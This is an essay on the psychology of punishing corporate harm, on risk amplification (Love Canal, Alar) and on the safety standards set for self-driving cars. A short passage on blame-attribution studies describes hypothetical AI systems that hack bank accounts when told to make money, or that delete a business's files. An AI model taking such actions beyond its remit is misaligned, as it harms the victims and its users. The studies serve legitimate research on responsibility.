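In 1972, a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The fuel tank ruptured and the car caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was badly burned. In 1978, a jury ordered Ford to pay Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and are added to compensation. The judge reduced the amount to $3.5 million.

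In the popular version of the story, Ford worked out that paying for burn deaths would be cheaper than fixing the Pinto, and the jury punished it for that calculation. This version comes largely from "Pinto Madness", a 1977 Mother Jones magazine article that publicised a Ford memorandum. The memorandum valued 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each, a total of about $49.5 million. Preventing them would have cost $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, or $137.5 million.

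The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected much of this story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford had written the memorandum for federal regulators, who were considering a new safety standard. It covered all the cars and light trucks sold in the United States in a year, not just Pintos, and it dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions. The regulators had supplied the $200,000 value of a life. The jury in Grimshaw's case never saw the document. Mother Jones had put burn deaths at 500 or more, while the government's count was 27. The Pinto was about as safe as other small cars of its time in overall deaths, though it did somewhat worse in rear-end fires.

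Schwartz's corrections do not clear Ford. Even without the famous memorandum, the jurors had reason to be angry about how Ford weighed cost against safety. They heard that the company's own crash tests had revealed the weak fuel tank before the car went on sale, and that Ford could have made the tank safer for a few dollars per car.

In a 1999 case against General Motors, the jury did see such a calculation. An engineer had estimated that fuel-fed fires cost the company $2.40 per car, using the same value of $200,000 per life. The jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which the judge cut to about $1.1 billion.

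Kip Viscusi tested whether the calculation itself provokes punishment in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000). Almost 500 people eligible for jury service read about a car company that had decided against a safety improvement and whose product had killed people. Participants tended to punish companies that had carefully compared costs and benefits more harshly than companies that had done no analysis. Awards were also higher when the company had assigned a higher value to each life. One likely reason is that participants used the company's figure as a starting point when setting the award.

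These jurors may have been rational. A written analysis proves that the company knew people would die, and American law treats conscious disregard of a danger as a reason for punitive damages. But if jurors punish companies for analyzing safety risks systematically, managers will learn not to put their analyses in writing.

Weighing a life against money offends people even when the life wins, so knowledge of the danger can't be the whole explanation. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and colleagues described a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars either on a transplant that a boy needed or on other things. Participants thought worse of an administrator who saved the boy after long deliberation than of one who saved him at once.

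### From outrage to dollars

Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein studied how people translate anger into a sum of money in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998). They gave short descriptions of injury cases to 899 people eligible for jury service in Texas. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, a second rated how severely it should be punished, and a third set the punitive damages.

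People largely agreed about which behaviour was outrageous and how much punishment it deserved, but their dollar awards varied widely. Differences between the cases accounted for only about 6% of the variation in individual awards. That share rose to about half when the researchers ignored the amounts and looked only at how each person had ranked the cases, because participants agreed much more about which company deserved the larger penalty than about what any penalty should be in dollars.

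The researchers explain this in three steps. The company's behaviour determines outrage. Outrage and the severity of the injury then determine how much people want to punish. Finally, each person has to convert that wish into dollars. The rating scales ran from 0 to 6 with a description at each end, but a dollar scale has no top and nothing to mark its middle. Two jurors who both rate a company's behaviour 5 out of 6 may write down $500,000 and $50 million, because one considers half a million a heavy penalty and the other considers it a light one. The size of the company affected only the conversion to dollars. People were no angrier with a large company than with a medium-sized one, but they thought it would take more money to punish it.

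Group discussion can push awards higher. In *Deliberating about Dollars* (2000), the same three researchers had about 3,000 people deliberate in mock juries, and 27% of the juries awarded at least as much as their most severe member had wanted beforehand. Real trials last longer and give jurors more guidance, and judges often cut the largest awards, as they did for Ford and General Motors. But even a small chance of an enormous award matters to a company deciding whether to sell a new technology. Although the company can predict fairly well which of its actions would anger a jury, it can hardly predict how much the jury would award.

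### When an algorithm does the harm

If outrage depends on bad motives, people should be less angry at a machine, because it has none. The philosopher P. F. Strawson distinguished resentment, which treats a person as answerable, from an "objective attitude", which treats him more as something to manage. *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters* quotes Strawson's remark about a person viewed with the objective attitude: "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him".

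Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested this idea in eight studies, reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. They drew on a real recruiting program at Amazon that marked down applications containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". In most of the studies, participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because its first-stage screener, either a self-learning algorithm or a human resources specialist, gave them low scores. The table gives average answers from three studies on scales from 0 to 100.

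| Judgement | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|
| The screener had a prejudiced motive | 59.4 | 74.7 |
| Outrage at the discrimination | 61.1 | 73.4 |
| Outrage at the company before the discrimination came out | 23.6 | 11.4 |
| Outrage at the company afterwards | 64.5 | 60.2 |
| The company is liable for intentional discrimination | 49.1 | 66.6 |

The 12-point gap in outrage at the discrimination is moderate. It was not statistically significant among the first 240 participants, and the researchers then recruited several hundred more, a practice that increases the chance of a false positive. But the final result was very strong statistically, and five further experiments, including one with about 1,500 Britons, found gaps in the same direction. A lack of technical knowledge does not explain these gaps, since among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, those who said they knew most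 about AI showed the largest one.

Participants also praised the company less for hiring unusually many women when an algorithm, rather than a person, had done the screening. Bigman and colleagues do not call the difference in outrage a bias, because a program may really be less prejudiced than a person.

The table also shows the main limit of the finding, which is that the smaller outrage applied mainly to the discriminatory act and the company itself benefited little. Participants disliked the company's use of an algorithm before they knew of any discrimination, and once they knew, they were about as angry with the company as if a person had done the screening. In another study, which compared the two kinds of company side by side, participants did judge the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly, 54 against 60. The result on liability is less surprising than it looks, because the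 question asked about intentional discrimination and participants doubted that the algorithm intended to discriminate.

The gap in outrage between biased algorithms and biased people disappeared when participants knew of prejudiced people behind the algorithm. In a study that measured outrage on a seven-point scale, a biased algorithm from a company known for treating women badly scored 5.83, and a biased person scored 5.85. The algorithm scored 5.52 when participants had no information about its programmers and 4.96 when the programmers were known for treating women equally. Describing the algorithm as humanlike made it seem more prejudiced but did not make people angrier.

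*Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior* (2025) describes this greater tolerance of AI as a common finding in psychology, but not all studies agree. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) found the opposite. In four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a person who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so the conflict is hard to attribute to rival groups of researchers. The conflict suggests that the motive people perceive depends heavily on how researchers describe the algorithm and on what participants have recently heard about AI.

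The largest recent test measured responsibility rather than anger. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Respondents held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. They assigned more responsibility when the public body had built the algorithm than when it had bought one, which gives officials a reason to buy algorithms rather than build them.

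People may also be most lenient towards machines when the harm is discrimination. Across many other scenarios, people tend to judge humans more harshly for unfairness and machines more harshly for physical injury. Differences in perceived intention explain much of the first pattern but not the second. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* reports that people felt more anger and fear towards an AI than towards a human driver. A mild reaction to a biased hiring program therefore doesn't mean that people will react mildly to a robot that injures someone.

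### Who takes the blame

A program can't pay damages, so it matters whom people blame instead. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, such as a system that deleted a business's files. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system.

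Three participants judging a case about a leaked manuscript show how the AI's share of the fault could be reassigned. Each had first given 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The first moved the AI's whole share to the company, which then had 55%. The second raised the other three shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, so the company received less of the fault than before.

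In 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI, participants did not transfer its full share of the blame to the company. This figure includes people who, like the second participant, only scaled up the remaining shares. In 27%, participants shifted more blame to the victim or user than scaling can explain, though some of that may be inconsistency, because people rarely give exactly the same percentages twice. Still, in most American states, a victim whose share of the fault rises receives less compensation. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by the legal scholar Valerie Hans showing that real jurors hold corporations to a higher standard than individuals but are also suspicious of people who claim to be injured.

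*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes a user who tells an AI system to make money, after which the system decides to hack bank accounts. Participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. When the researchers swapped the roles, and a human chose to hack the accounts after an AI asked for money, participants rated the human's blame at about 94. This fits the finding that people condemn a machine less than a person for the same act, although here the act was a crime with obvious victims.

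In a further experiment, when participants read that the developer had not tested the system's security before release, they saw the developer as a major cause of the theft and blamed the user less, while their opinion of the AI hardly changed. Another group read about a developer that had done the tests, learned that the system could attack banks and released it anyway to beat its competitors. Carro and Lagnado found that people judged the two developers about equally. That seems to conflict with Viscusi's result, in which companies that had studied a danger tended to fare worse than companies that had not. But the user had ordered the hacking only in the second story, and people may have directed at this deliberate criminal some of the anger they would otherwise have felt toward the developer.

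## How a small incident becomes a public crisis

Most people who are angry with a company after an accident have never met anyone who was hurt. They heard about the harm from journalists, officials or neighbours, who chose which parts of the story to pass on. In 1988 Kasperson and colleagues proposed a framework called the social amplification of risk, which covers how news of a danger reaches people and how their response then affects everyone else.

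### From the event to the ripples

The framework borrows its main idea from communications theory. A source sends signals, and each transmitter strengthens some of them, weakens or drops others, and passes on a new message. Kasperson and colleagues call the transmitters amplification stations. They include the scientists who assess a risk, the agencies that manage it, the news media, activist groups, and people's friends and coworkers.

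Filtering can begin before any journalist is involved. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was dealing with ethylene dibromide (EDB), a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. Americans were already very worried about chemicals in food and groundwater, so the agency concentrated on those two routes, although it knew that many people also breathed in EDB from leaded petrol. Politicians, reporters and the public therefore heard about the cancer risks from food and water, but not from the air.

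People who receive a message then have to interpret it. A report about EDB might contain a fact (the amount in a bag of flour), an inference (that this much could cause cancer), a value judgement (that it is above the permitted level) and a symbol, such as "big business". Kasperson and colleagues suspect that adding or removing symbols changes a message most. They also expect concern to grow when there are more reports, when experts disagree openly and when the presentation is dramatic. People check their interpretation against the views of friends, who often share their outlook, and then decide whether to ignore the danger or act on it.

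People's reactions to an incident can affect firms that had nothing to do with it, which Kasperson and colleagues compare to ripples spreading across a pond. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French cheesemakers were delighted at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it.

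An incident can also cost the rest of an industry more than it costs the company involved. In 1982 someone put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, and seven people in the Chicago area died. Burns, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Incorporating Structural Models Into Research on the Social Amplification of Risk*, cite an estimate that the poisonings cost shareholders of the manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, $2.11 billion. Other makers of over-the-counter drugs lost about $4.06 billion.

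The response to an incident can increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although Kasperson and colleagues consider shutdown and restart the riskiest phases of operation.

### How concern fades

Kasperson and colleagues list indoor radon among neglected risks. A 1980s news item reported an estimated 5,000 to 20,000 American lung cancer deaths a year from radon and quoted New York's health commissioner, who called it a "very significant public health threat". Kasperson and colleagues do not follow radon through the stages of their framework, but it is easy to see where the signal would weaken.

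Radon doesn't cause accidents that reporters can cover. It seeps out of the ground, so there is usually no company to blame. Householders feel fine after breathing it, which reassures them, much as each safe trip home reassures a driver. Their friends aren't worried either. Few people then demand testing or repairs, so politicians have little reason to act, and radon stays out of the news.

People may also pass on reassurance more readily than warnings. In the network experiment reported in *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, participants who might be facing a simulated disaster could send their neighbours "safe" or "danger" signals. Safe signals set off more chains of messages than danger signals did. When a disaster was coming, false safe signals spread further than warnings in the first round, but warnings spread further after that.

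### Accidents as warnings

Slovic's *Perception of Risk* measured signal potential with ratings of 30 hazards. People judged how much an accident involving each hazard would serve as a warning to society by providing new information about the chance of similar or worse accidents.

Even a deadly train wreck does little to make people expect more accidents, because trains are familiar. A small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory may hurt nobody, but people can take it as evidence that those in charge do not understand the technology or can't control it. If people draw that conclusion, whether or not it is sound, they will expect more accidents and demand action.

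Events other than accidents can also act as signals. Kasperson and colleagues suggest that people take a regulator's resignation on grounds of conscience as a sign that someone is hiding a risk, and a dispute among scientists over a study as a sign that nobody understands the hazard. If officials try to reassure residents by announcing that a contaminant in their drinking water is a very low risk compared with other risks, residents may conclude that the officials don't care about the people it will harm. These examples are plausible, but they are not survey results.

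### A model of 108 events

Burns and colleagues turned part of the framework into a statistical model. They used the New York Times index to choose 108 events, almost all in North America between 1976 and 1987, ranging from vaccine injuries to plane crashes and chemical leaks. Three scientists rated the physical consequences of each event, and the researchers counted follow-up stories in a news database. Students at the University of Oregon read a very short summary of each event and rated how incompetently such risks were being managed, how much danger similar events posed to people in future, and how they would respond. A panel of 12 specialists in fields such as law and journalism judged each event's political and economic impact.

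The students' willingness to take action did not rise with the number of deaths. On a scale from 0 to 8, it averaged 1.15 after they read that five people had died when a van hit a pickup truck, and 5.08 after they read that flour and pancake mixes contained high levels of EDB, although that summary mentioned no victims.

The model consists of linked regressions. Each coefficient shows how many standard deviations one variable tends to rise when another rises by one standard deviation. Multiplying the coefficients along a path gives an indirect effect, and adding the paths gives the total. Perceived managerial incompetence, for example, affects society in two ways. It makes people more willing to respond, and it makes them expect more danger in future, which also makes them more willing to respond:

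total effect = (0.42 × 0.50) + (0.18 × 0.24 × 0.50) = 0.23

Burns and colleagues then repeated the ratings with new students and a new panel. The table shows total effects on judged impact. The first column gives the published totals, and the other two are calculated from the published coefficients.

| Variable | First ratings | Second ratings | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public response | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
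| Scale (people and area exposed) | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Media coverage | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Property damage | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Perceived managerial incompetence | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Casualties | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Perceived future risk | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

In Burns and colleagues' most consistent result, perceived incompetence strongly predicted the public response in both sets of ratings. Future risk also predicted it in both sets, but less strongly, and casualties had no significant direct effect on it. They also concluded that perceived incompetence affects society more than the number of casualties does. That was true in the first set of ratings, but the two effects were equal in the second.

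The study is also limited as a test of cause and effect. The same students judged both the managers' competence and their own likely response, so a student who found a story alarming may have given high scores to both. Burns and colleagues measured what students said they would do, not what anyone did. Few of the events killed or injured many people (the average casualty score was 1.71 on a nine-point scale), which makes any effect of casualties hard to detect. The data are also correlations, so the researchers had to choose which way the causal arrows in their diagrams pointed.

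### How a belief feeds on itself

The Burns model treats public response as a single variable and leaves out how people influence one another. Kuran and Sunstein (1999) tried to explain this influence in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. In an availability cascade, people who hear a belief find it more plausible because it comes to mind more easily, and they repeat it to others. Two kinds of social pressure drive the process.

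The first is informational. People who know little about a danger reasonably take other people's opinions as evidence. Suppose the residents of a street each have one clue about whether their water is dangerous, such as a smell or a doctor's remark, and each clue is right two times in three. They start with no opinion and announce their views one after another. The water is safe, but the first two residents have misleading clues, so they say it is dangerous.

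The third resident's clue suggests the water is safe, but her two neighbours' clues suggest it is dangerous. Two clues against one make danger twice as likely as safety, so she agrees with her neighbours, and so does everyone after her. A hundred people may then call the water dangerous because of two clues. If people trust their own clue whenever the evidence is tied, the residents of such a street will settle on the wrong answer one time in five. If they pooled all hundred clues, they would almost never be wrong. False reassurance can spread the same way.

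The second pressure is reputational. People who privately doubt that the water is dangerous may keep quiet, or even say they agree, because they don't want to seem callous. Their silence adds to the informational pressure, since a newcomer who hears no doubts will assume that nobody has any.

Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start or steer a cascade "availability entrepreneurs". Their examples include environmental groups that publicise disasters and companies that publicise enormous punitive damages to win support for limits on lawsuits. They do not count a mass reaction as a cascade if people react without influencing one another, as when millions see the same plane crash on the news and each becomes afraid of flying.

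### Love Canal

Their main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. The Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste there between 1942 and 1953, covered it with soil and sold the site to the local school board for $1. A school, a playground and more than 200 houses were later built in the area.

After years of heavy rain the canal overflowed in 1976, and local papers began reporting residents' worries about their health. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump. The EPA said these levels were not threatening and the water was safe to drink. In June 1978 the newspaper stories alarmed a resident called Lois Gibbs, who went door to door with a petition and became the best-known campaigner.

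That August the state health commissioner declared an emergency and advised pregnant women and children under two to leave. He probably meant the advice as a precaution, but Gibbs asked what the dump would do to everybody else if it could hurt those groups. The governor, who was in a close race for re-election, soon agreed to move 239 families at the state's expense, and President Carter declared a federal emergency.

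Scientists who re-examined the evidence soon began saying that officials had exaggerated the danger. By then, according to Kuran and Sunstein, anyone who questioned the alarming data risked fierce criticism and accusations of joining a cover-up. In 1980 someone leaked an unreviewed study that reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, which experts later rejected as flawed. After the leak, residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which paid to clean up abandoned waste sites across the country.

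Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody has proved that Love Canal posed a significant risk to anyone. They cite later health studies that found nothing abnormal and a 1982 EPA survey that found "no evidence of environmental contamination". Their account of the contamination is hard to reconcile with the carcinogens that earlier tests had found in basements. The health studies are also weaker evidence of safety than they appear, because a few hundred families are too small a sample to reveal a modest rise in a rare disease.

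Wilson and Fuchs (2009), in *Publicity, Pressure, and Environmental Legislation*, dispute the lesson drawn from Love Canal. They call Superfund "critically valuable" and argue that campaigns like the one there do more good than harm, because Congress tends to do nothing without public pressure. They add that proof of harm can take a very long time, and that it makes sense for people without better data to judge by what has already gone wrong. Kuran and Sunstein accept that campaigns can draw attention to neglected problems. The EPA had been drafting a law on waste sites before Love Canal made the news. This supports both sides, because officials already saw a problem but needed the publicity to get a law passed.

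### Alar

Alar was a chemical that growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree longer. It contained a small amount of UDMH, a carcinogen. In January 1989, early results from the manufacturer's study showed more tumours in rodents given high doses of UDMH, but no change in those given moderate amounts of Alar. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, calculated from these results that the chemical would give cancer to 4,700 to 6,200 preschool children, or about one in 4,200 of those exposed.

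The NRDC planned its publicity about Alar so that consumers would see the message repeatedly in different places. The television programme *60 Minutes* showed an apple marked with a skull and crossbones, and the actress Meryl Streep founded a campaign group. Shops and schools stopped offering apples. One caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000, but demand had already collapsed, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar from the American market within the year.

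The size of the risk remains in dispute. The EPA later lowered its estimate to one in 250,000, while a United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people. If 20 to 26 million children were exposed, as the NRDC's figures imply, about 80 to 100 of them would develop cancer at the EPA's final rate. That is far fewer than the NRDC predicted, but still enough for a newspaper to take seriously. The scientists David Rall and Philip Landrigan, whom Kuran and Sunstein cite, maintained in 1998 that the case against Alar rested on "solid science". When apple growers sued the broadcaster, a court ruled that they could not prove its statements false.

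Kuran and Sunstein say their theory does not depend on any one example, but most of their evidence comes from case histories. To show that a reputational cascade took place, they would need evidence that people privately believed something different from what they said. The histories of Love Canal and Alar contain little such evidence, so residents and parents may have meant what they said.

### Passing the message on

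Experiments can show more precisely how a message changes. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier arranged people in 15 chains of up to ten. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles on triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, then discussed it with the second, who discussed it with the third, and so on.

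Much of the information was lost as people passed it on. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the second speaker's conversation and three reached the end, all distorted. The chains also ended on different topics, with one mostly about breastfeeding and another about Greenpeace protests. Positive statements disappeared faster than negative ones, so the conversations became more alarming.

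This was partly because speakers adjusted the message to their own views. Those who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to leave out the reassuring parts, although the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners then moved a little under halfway from their initial opinion towards the tone of what they heard. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (extremely dangerous), someone who starts at 0.65 and hears a conversation with 85% negative statements ends up at about 0.74.

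The participants' average starting point was about 0.65, so they were already inclined to worry. The growing negativity may therefore reflect this group rather than a general preference for bad news. In Moussaïd and colleagues' computer simulations, a chain of like-minded people pulled even a neutral message towards their initial view, and a relaxed group made the message more reassuring. The simulations offer one of the few precise accounts of how a single mechanism could produce both amplification and attenuation.

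In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested whether dread affects how information about a risk changes as people pass it on. Their 154 participants passed on written messages in seven chains about nuclear energy and seven about food additives. The first person in each chain read four documents with a balanced number of positive and negative statements. Each chain split in two at the sixth position, where one person read only the fifth person's message and another also read the original documents.

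Of the statements about nuclear energy, 74% were negative, compared with 65% of those about food additives. The proportion rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the food additive chains. However, the difference between the two trends was far from significant, so the experiment does not show that negativity grows faster for dreaded topics. Participants' own perception of risk also rose by about the same amount for both topics.

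The choice of articles may explain some of the gap. Both sets had the same balance of statements, but the nuclear articles described Chernobyl's dead pine forest and children with lumps on their thyroids, while the food articles discussed preservatives and the refining of grain. Because the experiment used only one topic of each kind, it cannot separate the effect of dread from the effects of other differences between reactors and additives.

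The sixth person distorted statements at a rate of 20% after seeing the original documents again, compared with 61% without them, but the share of negative statements did not differ reliably. People seem to have picked correct but alarming facts out of a balanced text. But with only seven chains per topic, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate calming effect. People who said they knew more about the topic beforehand changed their opinions less.

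### Testing the framework

In its general form, the social amplification framework is almost impossible to refute, because any rise in concern after an accident can be attributed to a station amplifying the signal and any fall to a station attenuating it. Kasperson and colleagues called it a framework rather than a theory in 1988 and left open whether it would ever predict particular reactions. In 2015, Moussaïd and colleagues still found little empirical testing of it. Particular versions can be refuted, however. One would have failed if casualties had strongly predicted the public response in the Burns model, and another if re-reading the facts had restored the balance in Jagiello and Hills's chains.

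The word "amplification" also implies an original signal of the correct strength, which fits badly with Kasperson and colleagues' denial that any "true" risk exists. The chain experiments avoid this problem by comparing each message with the articles that started the chain. They can show that people made a text more alarming without anyone having to decide how dangerous triclosan is. Love Canal has no such starting text, and experts disagreed about the danger there.

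The evidence that news coverage by itself makes people worry is weaker than the framework suggests. Burns and colleagues could not test this effect, because their students read the same short summaries whether an event had received hundreds of follow-up stories or none. Kasperson and colleagues relied partly on the finding that people's estimates of how common different causes of death are follow media coverage, but that finding did not hold up in Pachur's German and Swiss data. Editors also print what already worries their readers, as the Niagara Falls newspapers did at first. Coverage probably still mattered at Love Canal, since Gibbs began her campaign after reading it.

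Social media make it easier to count messages about an incident, but the count is a poor measure of alarm. After doctors diagnosed the first Ebola case in the United States in 2014, Twitter posts mentioning the disease rose from 100 to 6,000 a minute, as Jagiello and Hills report, and false claims that it spread through air, water and food soon appeared. During the 2009 flu pandemic, people sent nearly half a million Twitter messages about vaccination, but according to a study that Moussaïd and colleagues cite, only about a fifth expressed a clear opinion for or against it.

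The chain experiments don't establish what happens online either, because each participant heard from only one other person, whereas a social media user can see hundreds of reactions at once and often a link to the original report. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* describes a later experiment in which stress led people to pass on less alarm, so agitation doesn't necessarily make people spread more of it.

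## Self-driving cars: how much safer than people they are asked to be

Experts still disagree about how dangerous Love Canal and Alar were, so it is hard to say whether the alarm over them was excessive. Driverless taxis are easier to judge because American operators must report crashes to the federal government, and the largest, Waymo, also publishes its mileage. Researchers can therefore compare how safe people say they want driverless cars to be with how safe they are.

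### Inferring an acceptable risk

Few people have a number in mind for how many times safer a driverless car should be, so a survey can't easily ask for one. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) devised a method that doesn't require people to name a number and tried it on 499 people in China. Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 South Koreans in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*.

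Interviewers approached people in places such as parks and shopping malls and randomly gave each a questionnaire about either human-driven or self-driving cars, so no participant compared the two. Participants read statements such as "for every 10,000 persons per year, 1 person died in road traffic crashes", with eight frequencies from one in 1,000 to one in ten million. For each they chose "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The acceptance rate A is the percentage who chose one of the last two answers.

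Acceptance falls as the risk rises, and it falls by roughly the same amount for every tenfold increase in the frequency f. A straight line therefore fits the answers well if f is on a logarithmic scale:

A = a − b × log₁₀(f)

Here a and b are numbers that a computer estimates separately for each group. Solving the equation for f gives the frequency that any chosen percentage of people would accept:

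f = 10^((a − A)/b)

Half of the Koreans surveyed accepted one death a year per 100,000 people from human driving, but only about one per 455,000 from self-driving cars. The first risk is about 4.5 times the second. The table shows the average of this ratio for acceptance rates between 30% and 80%.

| Harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
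| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that people want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. They inferred this ratio from participants' acceptance of different levels of risk, so it depends heavily on how strongly people respond to changes in risk. Suppose acceptance is 13 percentage points lower for self-driving cars at every level of risk. If acceptance falls by 20 points for each tenfold increase in risk, the ratio is 10^(13/20), or about 4.5. If people responded twice as strongly, so that acceptance fell by 40 points, the same gap would give a ratio of only 2.1. Since people often respond too little to small probabilities, the method may make a modest preference for human drivers look like a demand for much greater safety.

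The survey also shows that stated acceptance is a poor guide to behaviour. The actual road death rate was about eight times the rate that half the participants would accept from human drivers in South Korea, and about 90 times that rate in China, yet people in both countries travel by car every day. For half the participants to accept them, self-driving cars would have to be 38 times safer than actual road traffic in South Korea and 376 times safer in China. The ratios between the death rates accepted for self-driving and human-driven cars are more believable than these figures, because any general reluctance to call a death "acceptable" affects both rates.

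### Trust, fear and driving skill

To find out why equal safety is not enough, Liu and colleagues asked 273 Korean students to imagine a taxi ride, some with a human driver and others in a self-driving taxi as safe as human drivers are on average. Another 120 Koreans imagined a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10, adjusted for age, sex and driving licence.

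| Rating | Human driver | Self-driving, equally safe | Self-driving, five times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and dread | 3.45 | 6.44 | 5.36 |
| Trust in the driving | 6.19 | 5.14 | 6.02 |
| Acceptability of the risk | 4.57 | 4.01 | 4.61 |
| Willingness to ride | 6.12 | 4.64 | 5.58 |

People feared the self-driving car much more than an equally safe human driver, and they found its risk less acceptable. In a statistical analysis that included both fear and trust, only lower trust explained the lower acceptance, contrary to what the affect heuristic predicts. An earlier experiment with 292 Chinese students had the same result. But fear helped explain why people were less willing to ride in the car, and it mattered more than trust. A person may therefore find the risk of driverless taxis tolerable and still not want to ride in one.

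The finding about trust may reflect doubt about the taxi's stated safety rather than a stricter standard for machines. The question asked how much participants trusted the taxi's driving performance, and someone who doubts the claim of equal safety will give a low answer. The analysis is also correlational, because the researchers changed the driver but did not separately change trust or fear.

The five-times-safer taxi was about as acceptable as the human driver, which fits the earlier ratios. But Liu and colleagues tested no values between one and five, so a taxi two or three times as safe might have been just as acceptable.

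Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in another article called *How safe is safe enough?*, point to a different cause, overconfidence. Most people think they drive more safely than average, so a car that is only a little safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than their own driving. Overconfidence was only part of the explanation, since many participants wanted the car to be even safer than they believed themselves to be.

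Some of this confidence is justified. If a tenth of drivers, including the drunk and the reckless, cause half of all crashes, the other nine-tenths have a crash rate 56% as high as the average. A car would have to be about 1.8 times as safe as the average driver to match them. A sober, careful driver is sensible to reject a car that is only as safe as the average driver, but might reasonably want that car to replace drunk drivers.

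People also react more strongly to a crash if a machine was driving. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people judged crashes of self-driving cars as more severe and less acceptable than equivalent crashes of ordinary cars. However, Awad and colleagues found that when a person and an automated system share control and both make a mistake, people tend to blame the person more. Legal training does not seem to remove the stricter standard for machines. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich found that sitting American judges who read descriptions of accidents treated a self-driving vehicle more harshly than a human driver in the same situation. People may judge machines more harshly partly because they feel betrayed when a device sold as protection causes harm.

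### Waymo's injury record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same places. It reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anybody (about 183 instead of 1,024) and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death (about three instead of 58). It also reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

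These differences are far too large to be chance, but the company is reporting on its own product. The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024 and finds that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, which is almost exactly the company's own figure.

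Human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police, while driverless-car companies had to tell the government about even scrapes and bumps. To allow for this, the IIHS study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted only incidents that the researchers thought a reasonable person would have reported, based on the description of each one. That left 22% of 736 crashes. On this basis, Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there were few miles to judge by. The method depends on the researchers' judgement and on mileage figures that Waymo supplies.

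Waymo deals with unreported crashes differently, by raising the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that the police never hear about. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion does not depend on it.

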